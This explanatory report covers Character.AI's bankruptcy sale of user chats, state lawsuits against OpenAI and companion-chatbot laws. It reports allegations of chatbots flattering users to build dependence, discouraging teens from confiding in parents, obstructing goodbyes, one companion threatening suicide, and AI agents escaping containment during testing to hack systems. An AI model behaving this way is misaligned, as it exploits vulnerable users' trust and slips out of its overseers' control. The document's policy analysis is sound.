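On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, to make the opening bid. It offered $10 million in cash and would take on some of the company's liabilities. Such a bidder, known as a stalking horse, sets a minimum price for the auction and usually receives a fee if somebody else wins, in this case $350,000.

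The signed contract went further on users' data than the template, but mostly in the buyer's favour. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, describes its main terms:

- Character.AI made statements about users' consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators, but these lapsed when the sale closed.
- The court had to let the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties".
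- The court had to find that the buyer was not liable for users' earlier interactions with the service.
- The court could not impose obligations on the buyer that it had not accepted.

The contract does not commit the buyer to any privacy or safety rules after the sale. Some of these terms are normal. Few investors would buy a company facing wrongful-death claims if they had to take on the claims, and asking 21 million account holders for consent would take too long for a company losing more than $8 million a month. The last term is harder to defend, because it means the court cannot protect users without giving the buyer a reason to withdraw.

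In late November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject these terms. According to the Illinois Attorney General, they objected that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the chats without telling anyone. The chats include sexual conversations with children as well as adults, and users' accounts of self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Each chat is linked to a profile, an internet address and, for users the company had flagged, a risk score. The attorneys general also said that federal law forbids companies from sharing personal information about children under 13 without a parent's verified permission.

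Saubestre, a privacy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley that a buyer would be bound by the old privacy policy but could change its practices with users' consent. The attorneys general read the proposed terms as freeing the buyer from the policy altogether. Who is right may depend on the wording of the court's order.

Saubestre also warned that removing names would not make the chats anonymous, because months of detailed conversation can identify a person. She thought customers should at least have to opt in before a company sells their data.

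The Consumer Federation of America told the judge that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit the chats, according to *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026). It also raised the possibility of deleting models. Chats can leave traces in any model trained on them, so a buyer who receives no children's chats may still receive a model that learned from them. Jones cites orders in which the Federal Trade Commission required companies to destroy such models, including a 2022 order against WW International, the company behind WeightWatchers, over data from children under 13. He argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how Character.AI built its models. The company may be able to provide some of this information, since it told its buyer that it had records of where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied.

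### The winning bid

Character.AI had tried to keep the identity of Smirks and Pangs' backer secret. Harrison Dupré reports that the judge accepted Smirks and Pangs as opening bidder only on condition that Character.AI reveal the backer. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm whose venture fund, Octave Fund I, owns Smirks and Pangs outright.

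Smirks and Pangs also won the auction on 1 December. Reports of the price differ because some give only the cash. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash at $24.7 million and the total, including non-cash items, at over $32 million. The company gives the larger figure. The often-quoted $10 million was the opening bid. A rival, Immersive Holdings, offered $22.5 million in cash plus non-cash items and will get the platform if the first sale is not completed.

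The cash price equals less than five months of the service's revenue, or about three months of its losses. Disney has said it will hire most of the staff, which will reduce the wage bill, but the new owner will still have to cut computing costs or earn more from each user. It could use cheaper models, limit free chat, raise prices or show more advertisements. It could also use the chats to choose the advertisements, as Meta does. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the opening bid already included the company's accounts with advertising networks. Octave has a financial reason to consider using the chats to target advertisements, but there is no public evidence that it plans to.

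### The company's reply

Character.AI disputes that the deal is a sale of chats. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it said that Smirks and Pangs was buying the service to keep it running and was not "a data buyer". It said user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but that the buyer would not receive under-18 users' accounts or associated data. It also said the buyer was committed to maintaining Character.AI's safety and privacy standards.

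Much of this is reasonable. In October the company expected to shut the app down unless someone bought it. The grief of Replika's users suggests how a closure would affect people attached to a character, and a new owner without the chat histories could not restore the companion they knew. Leaving out minors' accounts is also a real concession, made after the states objected to the sale of children's chats.

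But the exclusion probably doesn't cover every child. Character.AI can leave out only the accounts it knows or believes to belong to minors. The data may still include chats from a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20, or chats someone wrote at 16 before turning 18. The announcement doesn't say what will happen to the excluded chats, or to models trained on them.

The continuity argument also doesn't justify transferring every adult's chats. Character.AI has about 12 million active users worldwide but more than 21 million accounts in the United States alone. Even if every active user were American, about 9 million of those accounts would be dormant. Removing the 2.1 million minors' accounts would still leave roughly 7 million dormant accounts, and the real number is probably much higher. Their owners gain nothing from uninterrupted access, but the buyer would still get their conversations.

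A sale could treat active and dormant users differently. The buyer could take over a person's chats only after that person logged in and agreed to the new terms, and the company could delete the rest after a fixed period. Active users would keep their companions, and the buyer would get the customers it needs. The buyer would lose the dormant chats, which do little to help run the service but could be valuable for training models or profiling people.

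Judge Shannon is due to hold the sale hearing on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company hopes to complete the sale around 31 December. The judge could approve the deal, reject it or make approval depend on protections for users. If he demands more than Smirks and Pangs will accept, Immersive Holdings could still step in, but if both bidders refuse, active users may lose their characters. A modest first step would be to turn the buyer's public commitment to Character.AI's privacy standards into a court order. The buyer would lose little by accepting the order if it intends to keep that commitment.

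## The states' lawsuits against OpenAI and the laws on companion chatbots

State attorneys general are using bankruptcy law to contest the sale of Character.AI's chats, but that law doesn't help them against a company that can pay its debts. They are suing OpenAI under consumer protection law instead. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

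In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to warn OpenAI, Luka, Chai and other AI companies about chatbots that had sexually inappropriate conversations with children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). The following April, Iowa's office asked for permission to hire a private law firm for a possible case against OpenAI. Its request, *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026), recommended a contingent fee, so the firm's pay would depend on the outcome. Lawyers paid this way have a financial reason to seek large penalties, but that has no bearing on whether the allegations are true.

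Florida had already sued in June. Texas (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*) and California (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026) have also sued, bringing the total to at least eleven states. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026), but California's is a Democrat.

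### What the eight states allege

The main accusation is that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it had reason to know otherwise. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, treats Arizona's five counts as a guide to the suits that rely on consumer protection law alone. Arizona alleges that OpenAI

1. made false statements about ChatGPT's safety, its suitability for teenagers, human oversight and its app store age ratings;
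2. hid its use of dark patterns, namely human-like behaviour and sycophancy, to make users dependent;
3. unfairly offered a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing or age checks;
4. unfairly offered medical, legal and accounting advice that was unlicensed and often inaccurate;
5. hid its failure to contain AI agents during testing, which led to hacking incidents.

No court has yet decided whether any of this is true.

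The second count comes closest to accusing OpenAI of exploiting users' trust for money. The states say OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o that users returned to more often, which supports part of this claim, but no known insider account describes anyone asking for flattery.

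The claim about medical advice is harder to assess from examples, because a chat log can show that ChatGPT gave one person dangerous advice but not whether people with access to it make worse decisions overall. In the 2024 British experiment, access to a chatbot had no measurable effect on whether people chose the right action. The states have a stronger argument if OpenAI advertised more reliability than its own tests supported.

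Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). Arkansas invokes a state law on children's privacy and accuses OpenAI of collecting minors' data for targeted advertising. OpenAI says it doesn't show advertisements to users it believes are under 18, so Arkansas's claim may depend on what data the company collected and how well it can tell users' ages. Montana alleges that OpenAI took minors' data and precise locations without consent. Iowa also includes older people in its case because harm to them can increase the penalties. It says OpenAI actively courts them with special events.

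### Why the states use consumer protection law

Every American state has a law against deceptive or unfair business practices, and these laws can apply to chatbots without mentioning them. The privacy advocacy group EPIC wrote in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that "No law has an AI exemption." Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, argued that people had been harmed while Congress deliberated for more than a year (Carolino, 2026, *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*).

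The two main kinds of claim are deception and unfairness, though the details vary between states. A practice is generally deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Under the federal test, which many states follow in some form, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

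To prove deception, a state usually doesn't have to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death or illness, which would be hard because many things contribute to a suicide or a psychotic episode. The state can instead compare what OpenAI said with what OpenAI knew. Unfairness is harder to prove, since OpenAI can point to hundreds of millions of people who find ChatGPT useful.

The choice of claim also affects what OpenAI would have to change. If the sycophancy itself was unfair, the company would have to train its models to be less sycophantic, but if it only deceived people by hiding the sycophancy, it could in principle comply by telling them about it.

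The states want court orders that would change how ChatGPT operates, along with civil penalties, damages and the deletion of data. How a court counts violations could matter more than the size of each penalty. In a hypothetical case with a penalty of $10,000 per violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000 if the court counted 20 misleading statements. If the court instead counted each of 300,000 people who saw those statements, OpenAI would owe $3 billion.

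Some states also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show they are aligned with human values. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) records that Florida asked for a temporary injunction in September, before any trial. These demands have little to do with whether ChatGPT flatters teenagers. Adding them to the consumer claims may put more pressure on OpenAI, but it also gives a judge more reasons to think the states are asking for too much.

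The states are encouraged by the precedent of Meta's settlement. In August 2026, AsiaOne reports, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over teenagers' use of social media, which covered claims from nearly every state and required stronger protections for children. That case had years of evidence behind it, while Zweifel-Keegan describes the evidence in the OpenAI suits, mostly chat logs and whistleblowers' accounts, as limited so far. The suits could produce more, because each side can demand the other's documents before trial. Records of how OpenAI weighed users' return visits against their safety would be far more informative than more logs of disturbing chats.

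### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI says it has built stronger protections for young people than many of its competitors have. These include parental controls, reminders to take a break and ChatGPT for Teens, a version introduced in August 2026 that is meant to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content. The company also says it wants policies covering "the entire AI industry — not just one company". That is a fair point about the rules, since a teenager who leaves a safer ChatGPT may end up on a companion app with weaker protections, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled its own customers.

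All the incidents in the complaints may predate the teen version. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current product is less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's use of technology, said in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended and urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until they did.

OpenAI told reporters that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. If these figures are right, the typical teenager is not addicted, but a small group could still be using it heavily. For example, if 19 teenagers spend 10 minutes a day and one spends 100, the average is 14.5 minutes. A teenager who uses it for homework may also confide in it. Laura Zimmerman of Common Sense Media doubted that OpenAI knows which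 of its users are teenagers.

### How the private lawsuits differ

Dozens of private suits against OpenAI were already under way when the eight states sued. Individuals or families brought most of them, and they say that ChatGPT injured or killed someone. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the claims in seven of these suits, which include wrongful death, assisted suicide, negligence and defective design. Plaintiffs who win such cases receive damages, but they have to prove that the product caused a particular person's injury, which the states often don't have to do.

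Some private suits accuse OpenAI of commercial motives more directly than the states do. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o gathered intimate information about Lines's deteriorating mental state and used it to keep him hooked. It also alleges that competition led Sam Altman to overrule his safety team and squeeze months of testing into a week. Commercial pressure could plausibly hurt users through rushed testing, and internal emails could confirm that this happened. It would be harder to show that the model used Lines's confidences to hold his attention, because a chatbot that remembers someone's troubles in order to comfort him may produce the same messages.

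In the same week as the eight state suits, four more individuals sued OpenAI in San Francisco. A mother and her two children also proposed a class action over its collection of children's data. Bernard and Hendrix report that a California court has combined many of the earlier cases. But Florida's suit and the eight October suits are before nine different state courts, which may reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

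### California and New York require notices

States have also begun to pass laws specifically on companion chatbots. New York's took effect on 5 November 2025. California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service or productivity, most video game characters and simple voice assistants. General assistants such as ChatGPT probably fall under the law, since people use them for much more than productivity. As enacted, the law requires operators to do the following:

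- Tell users that the chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human.
- Maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.
- Tell users the operator knows to be minors that they are talking to AI, and remind them at least every three hours of continuing use to take a break.
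- Take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.
- Warn that companions may be unsuitable for some minors.
- From July 2027, report each year on crisis referrals and on the protocols for handling suicidal thoughts.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, so the law can be enforced even if the state doesn't sue. Its weakness is that some duties depend on whether an operator "knows" a user's age, which gives operators some incentive not to check.

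New York's law covers companions that remember past conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Their operators must have a way to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. They must also tell every user, adult or child, that the companion is not human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. A full year of violations would cost an operator at most about $5.5 million, roughly what Character.AI earned in August 2026.

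The crisis protocols could save lives, and they apply whether or not the operator has a commercial motive. The reminders look much weaker. Character.AI's active users averaged two hours a day, so most would presumably never have reached a three-hour reminder. The reminders also tell people that a companion is artificial, which most users already know. The woman whose Character.AI companion threatened suicide knew it wasn't real, but the threat still frightened her. In the book experiment, sponsorship labels also did little to protect people from a biased chatbot, though they are a different kind of notice.

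### The clause California dropped

Earlier versions of SB 243 would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Slot machines use unpredictable rewards, and a companion can do something similar by occasionally offering a special message, a new storyline or a rare confession. Legislators removed the provision before the final vote.

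The clause would have applied to the goodbye messages that promise "one more thing", and perhaps to training a chatbot on whether users write back. It was also broad enough to cover a language tutor that suggests practising again tomorrow or a therapist's app that reminds a patient to do an exercise, since both encourage more use. A narrower clause could have prohibited obstructing users who try to leave, or using simulated distress to sell something.

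On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred operators from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably prioritise validating the user over accuracy or safety, or engagement over safety guardrails. Newsom objected that the bill might effectively ban minors from using chatbots. His objection was reasonable, because no operator can yet guarantee that a language model will never flatter a child. A duty to test for such behaviour and reduce it would have been easier to meet.

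### Rules that go beyond notices

Montana's privacy law, which applies to online services generally, already contains a clause similar to the one California dropped. It prohibits using a "system design feature to significantly increase, sustain, or extend a minor's use" without consent. Montana is relying on this provision against OpenAI, so its case may show whether a chatbot's sycophancy counts as a design feature. The law has a weakness, because older teenagers can give the consent themselves, and a 16-year-old who enjoys a chatbot's company may well do so.

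The European Union's AI Act takes aim at manipulation itself. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour materially. Four conditions narrow the ban. The technique must

1. be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive;
2. appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision;
3. lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made;
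4. cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that break either ban can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Both bans cover a system that distorts behaviour, even if that was not its objective. This largely removes the need to prove that anyone planned the manipulation, which is where most attempts to blame an operator fail. The main obstacle is the requirement of significant harm. A goodbye message that keeps someone chatting for another minute and a half would almost certainly not meet it, but a chatbot that persuades a user in debt to take out a ruinous loan might.

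Another rule, in effect since August 2026, requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It has the same limits as the American notices.

China's internet regulator proposed the most direct controls on engagement in draft rules published in December 2025. The draft would forbid operators from designing chatbots to create emotional dependence or addiction, or to replace human contact. Companion chatbots would have to offer an easy way to exit and could not obstruct users who wanted to leave. Operators would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and get separate consent before training models on their conversations. The final rules may differ from the draft.

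The ban on obstructing an exit covers almost exactly the manipulative responses to goodbyes described in the research, and an inspector could test for them as De Freitas and colleagues did. But the draft also restricts what companions may say about politics and national security. A government that can control chatbots' speech to prevent manipulation may also use that power to keep information from users, so other countries would do better to copy the rule on exits than the regulator's general powers over speech.

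### The Federal Trade Commission's questions about engagement

In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion products work. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, test for harm to children and use what people tell the chatbots. The FTC did not include Luka, despite the earlier complaint about its Replika chatbot.

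The FTC can use this power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It does not appear to have published any findings yet, and they could take years. It ordered social media and video companies to hand over similar information in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. Chatbots have changed so fast that a report on the products of 2025 could be mostly out of date by the time it came out.

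On the day the eight states sued, the FTC reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic separate demands of more than 50 pages each. Zweifel-Keegan, citing Axios, writes that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. They could lead to a case about misleading safety claims, but there is no sign that they cover profiting from engagement, as the 2025 study did.

### Free speech and the industry's objections

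Operators can argue that a chatbot's replies are speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects from government control. Even if a language model has no rights of its own, its developers make choices about its output, and users have a right to receive information and ideas. A law against encouraging "too much" engagement could then resemble a law against writing gripping novels.

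The courts have not decided whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025 the judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI declined to hold, at that early stage, that it was, but she allowed the company to raise its users' right to receive speech. The case later settled, so no higher court will review her decision, and other operators can still argue that their chatbots' output is speech.

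Much of consumer protection law avoids First Amendment problems. The amendment does not protect false advertising, so a state can punish OpenAI for misleading parents about safety without regulating its chatbot's replies. The Supreme Court has also long allowed governments to require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell, and a notice that a companion is artificial seems likely to qualify. Such notices probably do little, but they are the rules most likely to survive in court, which helps explain why legislators favour them.

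Rules about design are less likely to survive a court challenge, but some might. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block most of a California law that restricts "addictive feeds" for minors on social media. A rule about how a chatbot's operator selects or rewards replies might survive on similar reasoning. But a feed arranges posts that other people wrote, while a chatbot's design is hard to separate from its words. For example, training a model to stop discouraging goodbyes changes what it says. A ban on charging users to make up with a chatbot after a quarrel would be easier to defend, because it regulates a sale.

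The industry also objects that different rules in each state raise costs, which OpenAI can absorb more easily than a small competitor. Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, agrees that the United States must win the AI race but replies that companies cannot deceive customers in their "rush for market share". His reply justifies banning deception, which honest companies don't need to compete, but it doesn't address the cost of complying with fifty reporting schemes. A single federal standard would help if it kept the stronger state protections.

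Age checks are the most difficult practical problem. To protect minors, an operator has to know which users are minors, which may mean collecting identity documents or analysing everyone's conversations for signs that they are young. Italy fined Luka partly for failing to keep children out, but if a companion app stored passports alongside sexual conversations, a leak would do much more harm. An operator can reduce this risk by having a separate service confirm only that a user is over 18. It can also give everyone, without checking their age, the protections that adults have little reason to refuse, such as a chatbot that doesn't try to keep users talking when they say goodbye.
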